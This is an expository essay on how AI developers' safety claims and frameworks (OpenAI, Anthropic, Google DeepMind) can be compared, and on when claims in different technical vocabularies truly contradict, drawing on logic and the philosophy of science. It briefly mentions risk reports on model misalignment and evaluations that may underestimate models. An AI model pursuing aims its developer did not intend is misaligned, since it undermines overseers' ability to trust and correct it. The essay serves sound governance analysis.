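# Comparing and contradicting safety claims written in different technical vocabularies

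## Safety claims and the documents that make them

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish documents about the dangers of those systems. These documents contain safety claims, which are statements that a given system, released in a given way, does not cause or enable more than a stated level of harm. For example, a developer might claim that its chatbot does not significantly help a person with little training make a biological weapon.

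Each developer sets its own definitions of "significant" help or a "critical" ability, chooses its own tests, and decides which results require it to act. A document's vocabulary consists of the technical terms it defines or presupposes and the rules for applying them. Because vocabularies differ, two claims can both be true even if they seem to contradict each other, and similar wording can hide a conflict.

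### The documents and who publishes them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own framework that September. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. In most frameworks, the developer picks a hazard, describes a level of ability at which it would become severe, tests its models against that level, and adds safeguards when a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve also set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

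The tests are called evaluations. Some ask a model biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts. Others give it a practical task. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses as evidence a test that places an AI agent in a simulated corporate network and records how far it gets through a 32-step attack.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and safety judgements. The framework defines "Critical", and the card reports whether the model meets that definition. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports, which cover all its deployed models and argue for an overall level of risk.

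Independent evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its reasoning. They increasingly work at the developer's offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on site, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Working there gives them far better evidence than a reader of the system card has, but they depend on the developer for access.

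### One claim taken apart

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its system card, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Astra "is our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" as the company's Preparedness Framework defines that level. This statement of danger is only part of the safety claim. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model at Critical, or even at the lower High level, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, so by releasing Astra, the company also asserted that its safeguards were sufficient.

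The quoted sentence gives only a model, a hazard area and the name of a level. Readers have to find the rest of the claim elsewhere, starting with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which explains in plainer words what Critical means. The full claim has seven parts, and changing any of them makes it a different claim.

| Part | In the claim about Astra | A change that makes it another claim |
|---|---|---|
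| Model version | GPT-6 Astra as released on 3 September | An earlier version from the middle of training |
| Release condition | Broad release, with safeguards | Downloadable weights, with safeguards that users can remove |
| Hazard | Finding and exploiting unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems | Helping to make a biological weapon |
| Actor | The model, with nobody guiding each step | A skilled attacker using the model as an assistant |
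| Baseline | None stated | What the same attacker could do with the tools of 2021 |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own evaluations and expert assessments | Tests by an independent evaluator |
| Confidence | Flat assertion | "Cannot rule out" |

OpenAI varied the last part over four weeks. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, *Path to Astra* stated "We now believe Astra meets" it, and two days later the card dropped the "believe". All four statements concern the same capability level, but the 7 August statement describes OpenAI's evidence, so it would have been true even if Astra fell short of Critical, whereas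 the card's statement would have been false.

Anthropic grades its confidence more finely in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers, among other things, the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of its headline claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Each of the four supporting claims is rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. Quoting a supporting claim as if it were the headline misreports Anthropic, even if the quotation is otherwise accurate.

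A model's name does not fully identify the system that a safety claim covers. On 29 September OpenAI added to the card an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The underlying model is the same, but an always-on agent is a different system from a chatbot, and a safety claim about the chatbot does not apply to the agent without further argument. The tests can also change. A week earlier, OpenAI had noted in the card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions.

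What Astra can do "with the right tools and access" stays the same whoever gets the model, but how much harm follows depends on the release conditions. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on expected harm. They set it at 1 for a public API, the interface through which outside customers run a model on the developer's servers. It falls below 1 when only vetted customers have access, and it can rise above 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy them, retrain them and remove their safety features. They call the multiplier a simplifying assumption and offer its values only as illustrations, so it is more a way to keep track of release conditions than a measurement of their effect.

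Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. The safety overview describes only the first criterion, and a reader told only that Astra is Critical could not tell which of the two OpenAI had established.

Evidence differs from the other items in the table because whether Astra can break into hardened systems does not depend on how OpenAI came to believe it can. But a published claim usually has the form "our tests show that X", and an outsider can accept X while rejecting the tests.

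### Thresholds, uplift and harnesses

Frameworks turn on thresholds, the points at which a developer has promised to do something. They come in three main kinds.

A capability threshold is a trigger defined by what a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do the listed things, whether or not anyone ever uses it to do them.

An outcome threshold is a trigger defined by the expected harm from a model's use. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, in the 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply it, an assessor needs to know about the model and also how many attackers there are, how often they succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Google DeepMind called the thresholds in that version "Critical Capability Levels", so a threshold's name does not reliably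 show whether it is defined by capability or by outcome.

A rate-of-progress threshold is a trigger defined by how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for the automation of AI research, which the company would consider crossed if, among other conditions, progress ran at double its earlier rate. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined yearly gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. Testing a single model cannot show whether the rate has doubled, because the rate is a trend across several models.

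Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with a model, compared with a stated baseline without it. If 10 in 100 novices can complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 25 in 100 can do so with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points over the search engine. It would probably be larger if the baseline were a textbook and smaller if it were last year's chatbot, so an uplift figure means little until the baseline is known. Developers use different baselines. For its High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

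A model's score depends partly on the harness, which is the software, tools and computing budget used to test it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). These included prompting the model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester lets the model try a task several times and keeps the best attempt. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Even so, a result such as "the model failed 80% of the tasks" applies to the model with a particular harness, and a better-equipped tester might get a different number from the same model.

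### Why the vocabularies differ

History explains most of the differences. Anthropic wrote its framework in 2023 and OpenAI drafted most of its own in December of that year, before there was any agreement on what such a document should contain. In May 2024, the month in which Google DeepMind's first version appeared, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have joined since. The signatories promised to set thresholds "at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The commitments did not specify wording for those thresholds, so each company decided separately which risks to cover, what counted as severe and how to measure the risks.

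Legislation has since made some of this compulsory, but not uniform. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds are still the developer's own, since the provision, as METR quotes it, refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

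The same word often has different meanings in different documents. OpenAI uses "critical" for the higher of two levels, whereas Google DeepMind uses it in the term "Critical Capability Level", which means a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. "Catastrophic" is more confusing. The California statute applies it to risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic explicitly declines to adopt a statutory definition in its policy and uses the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but probably not Anthropic's. A company could therefore tell the state that a model poses a catastrophic risk and say in its own policy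 documents that it does not, without contradicting itself.

Vocabularies also change over time, and a claim that a model is "below the threshold" needs a version number to be checkable. These are the current versions of the three main frameworks:

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
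| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic's entry is the most certain because its version list, updated on 2 December, still has 3.4 at the top (Anthropic, 2026). Its framework has also changed the fastest, with five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic issued one of these, 3.1, partly because readers had found two possible meanings in the phrase that defined the threshold for AI research.

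OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because the document no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. Since May OpenAI has also had a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

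As of July 2026, the latest version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that Google DeepMind listed was 3.1. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version merges two risk domains that version 3.0 had kept separate, misalignment and machine-learning research. It also adds a glossary.

Anterola and colleagues argue that when thresholds are incomparable, a company can release a model on weaker conditions than its competitors while claiming to honour much the same commitments, which puts pressure on the others to follow. They also note that the same level of ability can meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity without triggering Google DeepMind's. Suppose OpenAI reports that a model has crossed its threshold, and Google DeepMind reports that an equally able model has not crossed its own. Can these claims conflict when neither company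 has used the other's terms, and how would somebody translate one claim into the other's vocabulary to find out?

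## What it takes for two claims to contradict each other

Two claims are contradictory if exactly one of them is true, whatever the facts are. For an AI model M, "M adds at most 1 billion dollars a year to the damage from cyberattacks" and "M adds more than 1 billion dollars a year" are contradictory. Two claims are contrary if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "At most 1 billion" and "more than 5 billion" are contrary, since a figure of 3 billion would make both false. Claims that can both be true are merely different, even if they sound opposed.

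Refuting a claim proves its contradictory, but not its contraries. Showing that M adds more than 1 billion dollars of damage refutes the claim that it adds at most 1 billion, but doesn't settle whether it adds more than 5 billion. The distinction doesn't matter when the question is only whether two developers can both be right. Logicians call claims inconsistent if no possible situation makes all of them true, so contradictory and contrary pairs are both inconsistent.

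Inconsistency is easy to spot when both claims give figures in dollars. It is harder to spot in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cybersecurity thresholds, because OpenAI's concerns what a model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns the harm expected from it. Mathematical logic has an exact answer for an idealised form of this problem.

### Conflict requires a shared sentence

We can idealise by writing both claims in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations. Its logical words are "and", "or", "not", "all", "some" and "is identical to". A text's other terms make up its signature, which Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, compares to "a sort of vocabulary". A theory is a set of sentences in some signature. A developer's theory would contain its claim about a model and the definitions and rules behind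 that claim.

William Craig proved in 1957 that whenever one first-order statement implies another, there is a third statement that follows from the first, implies the second, and contains only terms that occur in both. Logicians call this third statement an interpolant. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives an example in which "there are cats, and all cats are big and green" implies "something big is a cat or a dog". The word "green" occurs only in the premise and "dog" only in the conclusion. "There is a big cat" uses neither word and is an interpolant. "There are cats, and all of them are big" is also an interpolant, so an implication can have more than one.

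Abraham Robinson's joint consistency theorem, which follows from Craig's, is about conflict. In plain words, two texts that are each consistent can conflict only if they disagree about some sentence that both have the words for. Exactly, for consistent first-order theories T₁ and T₂:

Two theories T₁ and T₂ are jointly inconsistent if and only if some sentence φ, containing only non-logical terms that occur in both theories, follows from T₁ while not-φ follows from T₂.

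If there is such a φ, the theories conflict. To prove the other direction, suppose they conflict. By the compactness theorem, any inconsistency in first-order logic arises from finitely many sentences, so a finite part of T₁ conflicts with a finite part of T₂. Let α be the conjunction of the sentences in the part from T₁, and β the conjunction of those in the part from T₂. Since α and β cannot both be true, α implies not-β. By Craig's theorem, there is a φ in the shared terms such that α implies φ and φ implies not-β. Then β implies not-φ, so φ follows from T₁ and not-φ follows from T₂.

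The sentence φ states what the two parties disagree about in terms that both of them use. Some proofs of Craig's theorem show how to construct the interpolant φ from a proof of the implication, so anyone who can prove that two texts conflict can also extract a sentence on which they conflict.

A single sentence cannot always capture everything a text implies in a smaller vocabulary. Ten Cate and Comer give the example of a theory that puts things in an order with no first and no last member. The theory implies that there are at least two things, at least three, and so on without end, but no single sentence in purely logical vocabulary both follows from the theory and implies all of these claims. A finite summary of a safety framework in neutral terms might therefore be enough to compare the framework with one rival but fail to reveal a conflict with another.

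If two theories have no technical terms in common, φ can contain only logical words, which can express only how many things there are. "There are at least two things", for example, becomes "there is an x and there is a y, and x is not identical to y". The theories can therefore conflict only over how many things exist, as when T₁ implies that there are exactly two and T₂ implies that there are exactly three. Nobody disputes a safety claim on those grounds, so a real conflict between safety claims requires common terms from somewhere.

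### An invented dispute

Suppose developer A's framework has a rule that any model below level 2 adds at most $1 billion of damage a year, and A claims that model M is below level 2. Developer B has examined the same model and claims that it is "High". In B's framework, a model is High if it can automate intrusions, which means breaking into computer networks with nobody guiding it. A newspaper would probably report that the two companies disagree about whether M is dangerous.

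The two claims need not contradict each other. The two texts share only the name M, and one possible situation in which both claims are true is enough to show that they are compatible. For example, M might be able to break into networks unaided, but most of its targets repair their flaws quickly, so the added damage is 200 million dollars a year. M can then be below A's level 2 and High by B's definition.

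A bridge principle, an added statement that connects terms of one vocabulary with terms of another, can change this. Let it be "any model that can automate intrusions adds more than 1 billion dollars of damage a year". The argument now runs:

1. M is High (B's claim).
2. So M can automate intrusions (B's definition).
3. So M adds more than 1 billion dollars of damage a year (the bridge).
4. M is below level 2 (A's claim).
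5. So M adds at most 1 billion dollars of damage a year (A's rule).

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The theorem's φ is the sentence in line 5, which could not be stated or denied in B's terms until the bridge added the word "damage" to B's side of the argument.

An implication between automation and damage is enough for a bridge, if it runs in the right direction. The bridge does not have to define either in terms of the other. "Only models that can automate intrusions add more than 1 billion dollars" connects the two vocabularies but produces no conflict, because a model could still automate intrusions and do little damage.

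A can avoid the contradiction by rejecting the bridge. The two claims and the bridge cannot all be true, but any two of the three can. If A accepts that M can automate intrusions, it must reject the bridge, not just stay neutral about it, because the two claims together imply that the bridge is false. A must then hold that M is a counterexample, a model that breaks into networks unaided and still adds no more than 1 billion dollars of damage. That is a substantial claim about attackers and defenders, and people can bring evidence against it. If A doubts B's tests instead, it does not have to reject the bridge.

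A cannot avoid the contradiction by rejecting the bridge if its own documents commit it to that bridge or to another one linking the two claims. Suppose A's framework also lists automated intrusion among the abilities that put a model at level 2. Then B's finding, if correct, puts M at level 2 without any estimate of damage. Anyone who says that A and B contradict each other therefore needs to state the bridge and which of the two companies accepts it.

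Some additions to the texts do not connect their vocabularies. Ten Cate and Comer study implications that hold only given a set of background statements. In their arithmetical example, two statements describe a number as positive, one as some number plus one and the other as greater than zero. Only arithmetic connects them, and any interpolant has to use an arithmetical symbol that they do not share. But Ten Cate and Comer prove that if the background divides into a part for each statement, and these parts introduce no further common terms, there is an interpolant that uses only terms the two statements share.

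If A and B each publish a glossary, and the glossaries have no new terms in common, any conflict they reveal must concern a sentence in terms the claims already shared. For A and B, the only such term is the name M. Glossaries help when the definitions on both sides lead to the same terms, such as dollars, deaths or success on a named test.

### When the bridge is only probable

Few connections between a model's abilities and the resulting harm hold without exception. Suppose that an assessor thinks B's claim, if true, makes damage above 1 billion dollars 90% likely. A's claim rules out damage above 1 billion. So both claims can be true only if B's is true and the damage nevertheless stays at or below 1 billion:

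P(A and B) ≤ P(B and damage at most 1 billion) = 0.1 × P(B)

In this formula, A and B stand for the two developers' claims. The formula gives an upper limit because A may require more than low damage. An assessor who thinks B is 60% likely to be true must put the chance that both claims are true at 6% or less.

The assessor's confidence in A's claim is limited too. The chance that both claims are true is at most 6%, and the chance that A's is true and B's is false is at most 40%, so A's claim can be at most 46% likely. More generally, nobody who accepts the 90% figure can consistently think each claim at least 55% likely, even though the claims do not contradict each other.

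The bound falls as the connection gets stronger, reaching zero at 100%, as with the strict bridge. At 50%, the chance that both claims are true could be as high as half the chance that B's claim is true, so the claims don't conflict much. A can again avoid the conflict by disputing the figure. It might shift the argument from what M can do to who can use it, pointing out that only vetted customers have access and that the assessor should therefore lower the 90% to 20%. The bound would then rise from 6% to 48%.

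### Translation

A bridge may connect only two terms, whereas a translation covers a whole vocabulary. Logicians make the idea of translation precise by defining an interpretation. *When Bi-interpretability Implies Synonymy* (Friedman and Visser, 2025) defines an interpretation of a theory U in a theory V by three requirements.

- Each basic term of U is paired with a formula of V that has the same number of gaps. "x is below level 2" becomes a condition on x in V's terms, and "x is more capable than y" becomes a condition on x and y.
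- Logical structure stays as it is. The translation of "not φ" is "not" followed by the translation of φ, and likewise for "and", "all" and "some". The last two may be restricted to a domain, meaning those objects in V that stand in for U's objects.
- The translation of every theorem of U is a theorem of V.

The last requirement is that whatever follows from A's framework must, once translated, follow from B's. For example, if A's framework implies that every level 3 model can do whatever a level 2 model can, B's framework must imply the translation of that sentence. Without this requirement, any dictionary from A's terms to B's would count as a translation. The requirement also means that whenever A's framework lets A infer one statement from another, B's framework supports the same inference between their translations.

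Translated statements may have consequences that the originals lacked. In *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, van Benthem (2026) requires that a faithful translation between two logical systems make one translated statement follow from another exactly when the first original statement follows from the second. If a translation is unfaithful, a critic could derive a damaging conclusion from A's translated claims even though nothing A wrote supports it.

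Interpretation can also work in one direction only. *On Generalization of Definitional Equivalence to Languages with Non-Disjoint Signatures* (Lefever and Székely, 2018) describes earlier results by Lefever and Székely, who had translated relativistic kinematics, the theory of motion in special relativity, into classical kinematics and shown that no translation exists in the other direction. They had also identified the difference as a "primitive ether", which makes special relativity equivalent to classical kinematics when added to it.

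Alessandro Padoa's method can prove that a vocabulary cannot define a term, whereas a failed search for a definition cannot. The method is to describe two situations that are alike in everything the vocabulary can express but differ in how the term applies. Ten Cate and Comer give an example about height. In one situation Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cat, and in the other Ann is taller than Cat and Cat is taller than Bob. Ann is the tallest in both, but the order differs, so "taller than" cannot be defined from "tallest". "Tallest" can be defined from "taller than", since the tallest person is the one nobody is taller than. Evert Beth proved that Padoa's method is complete for first-order theories, meaning that such a pair of situations exists for every undefinable term.

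Such a pair is easy to find for A and B. Suppose M has exactly the same abilities in two situations, but defenders repair their flaws within a day in one and within a year in the other. The damage will differ, so A's word "damage" can't be defined in terms of M's abilities alone. To define it, B would have to add terms for defenders, and probably for attackers as well.

### Degrees of equivalence

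Two theories are mutually interpretable if each has an interpretation in the other, but the two translations need not undo each other. *Bi-interpretation in weak set theories* (2020) describes how a structure that satisfies one theory can be used to build a structure for the other, which can then be used to build a structure for the original theory. This last structure satisfies the original theory but need not otherwise resemble the first. A's statement that M is below level 2 could be translated into B's vocabulary and come back as a statement that M is below level 3.

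Definitional equivalence rules this out by requiring that each theory can define all the other's terms, and that any statement translated into the other theory and back is equivalent to the original. Put another way, theories A and B are definitionally equivalent if definitions of B's terms can be added to A, and definitions of A's terms to B, so that the two enlarged theories have the same consequences. As Weatherall explains, adding a definition gives a theory a new word but doesn't let it express anything new.

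Friedman and Visser's examples include the two usual ways of describing an order, with "less than" or with "less than or equal to". Each can be defined using the other. "x is less than y" means "x is less than or equal to y, and x is not y", and "x is less than or equal to y" means "x is less than y, or x is y". Translating a statement with one definition and then translating the result with the other gives a statement equivalent to the original.

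Bi-interpretability lies between these two relations. The round trip leads to a copy with the same structure as the original, and the match between the two is definable in the theory itself. Chen and Meadows (2025), in *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart*, compare a theory on which there are infinitely many things with a theory that adds only a name for one of them. Going from the richer theory to the barer one discards the named thing, and going back constructs an extra thing to carry the name. The theories are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent, because nothing in the bare theory picks out which thing had the name.

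Chen and Meadows consider bi-interpretability good enough for most mathematical purposes. Translating safety claims requires a stricter standard, because a translation that preserved the whole pattern of a developer's claims but attributed the dangerous abilities to a different model would be useless.

Checking for a contradiction requires much less than establishing equivalence. If A's framework has an interpretation in B's, one can translate A's claim about M into B's framework and check whether it is consistent with B's claim. The result is only as reliable as the translation, and someone free to choose the translation can make a contradiction disappear.

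### Quine's swapped words

Two texts can also contradict each other on paper while agreeing in substance. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, takes a formulation of physics and swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout, assuming that neither word is essential to reports of observations. The new text contradicts the old one because it contains sentences about "electrons" that the old one denies. Yet both imply the same observations, and an ordinary reader would say they differ only in terminology. Adeel (2015), in *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination*, stresses that Quine agrees with this reader and counts the two texts as formulations of the same theory.

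Quine generalised from the example. He proposed that two formulations express the same theory if they imply the same observations and some reinterpretation of the predicates makes one logically equivalent to the other. A predicate is a term for a property or relation, and reinterpreting it means replacing it throughout with a formula. In the example, swapping "electron" and "molecule" is enough.

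Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, found Quine's condition too permissive. To adapt one of their counterexamples to safety claims, suppose that exactly one model exists. According to one text it is tested, and according to a second it is tested and safe. Replacing "tested" in the first text with "tested and safe" makes it equivalent to the second, so the two texts meet Quine's condition, even though the first leaves open whether the model is safe. Barrett and Halvorson repair the condition by requiring translations in both directions that undo each other. For theories with no terms in common, the repaired condition coincides with definitional equivalence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour had proposed as the standard in 1970.

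Even the repaired condition can pair texts that contradict each other. In another of Barrett and Halvorson's examples, again restated, one text describes the only model in existence as safe and the other describes it as not safe. Reading "safe" as "not safe" turns each text into the other, and doing so twice restores the original. If "safe" has its ordinary sense in both texts, exactly one of them is true, so two texts can match perfectly in form and still disagree completely. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) accordingly counts two formulations as theoretically equivalent only if they match formally and also have the same interpretation, in the everyday sense of what their terms are about. The signature alone does not contain the interpretation, so one has to look at how the authors apply their terms.

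Two theories can contradict each other even if they predict the same observations. In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory, particles always have definite positions, whereas in the standard formulation they never do. Weatherall reports that physicists widely take the two to make the same predictions but rarely regard them as equivalent. Glymour concluded that at most one of two such theories can be true. Similarly, two safety frameworks could require safeguards for exactly the same models but rest on contradictory accounts of what makes those models dangerous.

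Scott Soames argued that Quine could not consistently allow such rivals. If the observations that a theory fits determine its meaning, then theories that fit the same observations mean the same thing and are true or false together, yet incompatible theories cannot both be true. Adeel answers that Soames overlooked the condition about predicates. Texts that differ only in wording count as one theory, but rivals that no reinterpretation can reconcile count as two, even if they fit all the same observations. Quine added that a reconciling reinterpretation might exist and never be found, in which case people would keep treating a difference in wording as a disagreement.

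Swapped words also cause a technical problem, because many definitions of equivalence assume that the two theories share no terms. Lefever and Székely show that if we drop this assumption in one natural way, T₁ can be equivalent to T₂ and T₂ to T₃ without T₁ being equivalent to T₃. Their preferred definition avoids this by letting us rename a theory's terms during the comparison.

Renaming is a sensible precaution with safety documents too. If we label every technical term with its source, "catastrophic" becomes "catastrophic-in-California-law" in one text and "catastrophic-for-Anthropic" in the other. This removes the apparent contradictions, but it also removes the real ones, because the texts now share almost no terms. To show that two claims conflict, someone then has to say which terms mean the same thing. Nobody will dispute that "dollar" means the same in both texts, but "catastrophic"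 does not, because California's definition includes much smaller harms than Anthropic's. Even two texts with identical wording therefore conflict only on the assumption that their words mean the same, which is usually too obvious to mention. (The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that certain all-embracing scientific theories share no meanings with their rivals, but a safety framework is not a theory of that kind.) When it is doubtful whether a word means the same in both texts, the parties can try describing what they mean without it.

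### Vague terms and ordinary language

In first-order logic, every term either applies to a thing or does not, but many terms in safety claims are vaguer. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure from 10% to 15%. One developer calls the uplift significant and another denies it. Formally, they contradict each other, and the shared sentence is "the uplift is significant". But if usage permits any cutoff between 3 and 8 percentage points, both developers are using the word acceptably and may agree about every fact. Replacing "significant" with "at least 5 points" makes the theorem applicable again, but it attributes to both developers a number that neither chose.

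Claims in ordinary language also depend on context for much of their meaning. "M does not enable serious cyberattacks" might be about M with or without its safeguards, and about attacks by experts or novices. Somebody has to settle these points before the claim can be translated into a formal language. Craig's and Robinson's theorems apply only to the formal version, so they cannot show whether it is what the developer meant.

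Safety claims often use words such as "could" and "would", which cause a further difficulty. Logicians usually treat these words with modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary. Ten Cate and Comer note that modal logics with "all" and "some" typically lack the interpolation property. Two claims about what a model could do might therefore conflict even though no sentence of the same logic can state the point of conflict using only the terms they share. Logicians have restored the property by adding devices to the language that name particular possible situations and refer back to them. For a safety claim, the equivalent would be to replace "M could enable a serious attack" with a description of the situation, including who has access to M, what tools they have and what defences they face.

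Craig's theorem also fails if only worlds with finitely many things are allowed. Ten Cate and Comer give a counterexample with two theories that have no terms in common. In the first, everything is divided into groups of two, and in the second, everything is divided into groups of two except for a single group of three. In a finite world, the first theory requires an even number of things and the second an odd number, so they contradict each other. But no first-order sentence that uses only logical words can express that the number of things is even. This exception hardly matters for most safety claims, because a text that gives amounts of damage or probabilities refers to numbers, of which there are infinitely many.

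## Kuhn and Feyerabend on theories without a common measure

Writing a bridge principle requires a language that contains the terms of both vocabularies. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, two philosophers of science at Berkeley, argued in separate publications that some pairs of scientific theories have no such language. They called these theories incommensurable, or lacking a common measure.

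The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length goes into both a whole number of times. They are still easy to compare. The diagonal is longer, and if the side is 1 metre, it is between 1.41 and 1.42 metres.

Kuhn and Feyerabend used the word "incommensurability" in slightly different ways. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn wrote that he had used the word more broadly, while Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims about incommensurability itself. They agreed that scientific terms often change their meaning when the theory changes, and that nobody can then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

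### Feyerabend's argument

Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), attacked the view that a new theory explains an old one by implying it, with the meanings of the old terms intact. He was concerned only with comprehensive theories such as Newton's mechanics or quantum theory. Generalisations like "all ravens are black", which people test by looking at ravens, were a different matter. With an assumption about evidence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* makes explicit (line 4), his argument is:

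1. The principles of a comprehensive theory fix the meanings of its main terms, including those its supporters use to report observations.
2. Two rival theories have inconsistent principles.
3. So even a word that occurs in both theories means something different in each, and neither theory can define the other's main terms.
4. A prediction counts for or against a theory only with the meaning that the theory gives it.
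5. So no prediction of one theory is formally consistent or inconsistent with a prediction of the other.

Feyerabend compared human observers to measuring instruments, whose readings have to be interpreted with a theory. Somebody who has no theory of voltage learns nothing from the needle of a voltmeter. Chemists once believed that burning bodies gain or lose a substance called phlogiston, so they took a change in weight after burning as a measure of phlogiston. Later chemists made the same measurement and interpreted it differently. Feyerabend argued that, in the same way, a situation causes a human observer to utter a sentence, but a theory determines what the sentence means.

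Feyerabend's main example for lines 2 and 3 is impetus. In the medieval impetus theory, every motion needs something to keep it going, so a stone that keeps moving after it leaves the hand must have received an inner force from the hand, its impetus. In empty space the impetus stays constant and the stone moves in a straight line at constant speed. Newton's first law predicts the same motion, and Newton's momentum (mass times velocity) even has the same numerical value as impetus. But impetus causes the stone's motion, whereas momentum is a result of it. Newton's theory has no force that keeps the stone moving either. By his second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and the stone isn't accelerating, so the force on it is zero while its impetus is not. Feyerabend concluded that Newton's theory has no reasonable definition of impetus.

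He also considered a bridge, "impetus = momentum", in which each word keeps the meaning it has in its own theory. A believer in impetus can accept this, but a Newtonian cannot, because it implies that an inner force pushes along every body that has momentum.

Temperature is a more modern case. Thermodynamics defines the ratio of two temperatures using an ideal reversible engine. If the engine absorbs 400 joules of heat at the higher temperature and gives off 300 at the lower one, the ratio is 4 to 3. Feyerabend argued that this definition, together with the requirement that the ratio be the same for every substance, implies a second law of thermodynamics without exceptions. In the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and small amounts of it can flow back and forth by chance, so nothing in that theory fits the older definition exactly.

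These examples make line 3 plausible for certain terms, but line 2 is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Principles can be inconsistent only if they share terms, as Robinson's theorem requires. The two theories contradict each other about whether a force is acting on the stone only if "force" means the same in both. Feyerabend anticipated this objection and offered to use "cause" instead. If someone replied that "cause" had changed its meaning too, he answered, this would only confirm that Newtonians cannot define impetus. It would confirm that, but it would also remove his reason for calling the principles inconsistent. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, reports that the philosopher Dudley Shapere asked whether such theories would be rivals at all.

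In later work, Feyerabend argued that the theories are rivals because they disagree about what exists. If Newton's theory is true, there is no such thing as impetus, so it and the impetus theory cannot both be true, even if their predictions cannot be compared. Only someone who understands both vocabularies can tell that the theories are rivals.

Line 5 also needs rewording, because two ordinary predictions with no terms in common are trivially consistent. Feyerabend needs the claim that neither prediction has any bearing on the other.

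### "The ball fell down"

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the sentence "The ball fell down" as an illustration. According to the entry, an Aristotelian who says this means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while a Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the Earth's centre of mass. So if the Aristotelian says it and the Newtonian says "The ball did not fall down", they do not contradict each other.

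The Aristotelian half of this is doubtful. In Feyerabend's account, impetus keeps a thrown body moving, and the body drops when it loses its impetus. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, gives a falling stone as the Aristotelian's standard example of motion without a force. It would be better to say that for the Aristotelian the ball moved to its natural place of its own accord. This makes the difference in meaning clearer, because the Newtonian can infer from the sentence that a force acted on the ball, and the Aristotelian that none did.

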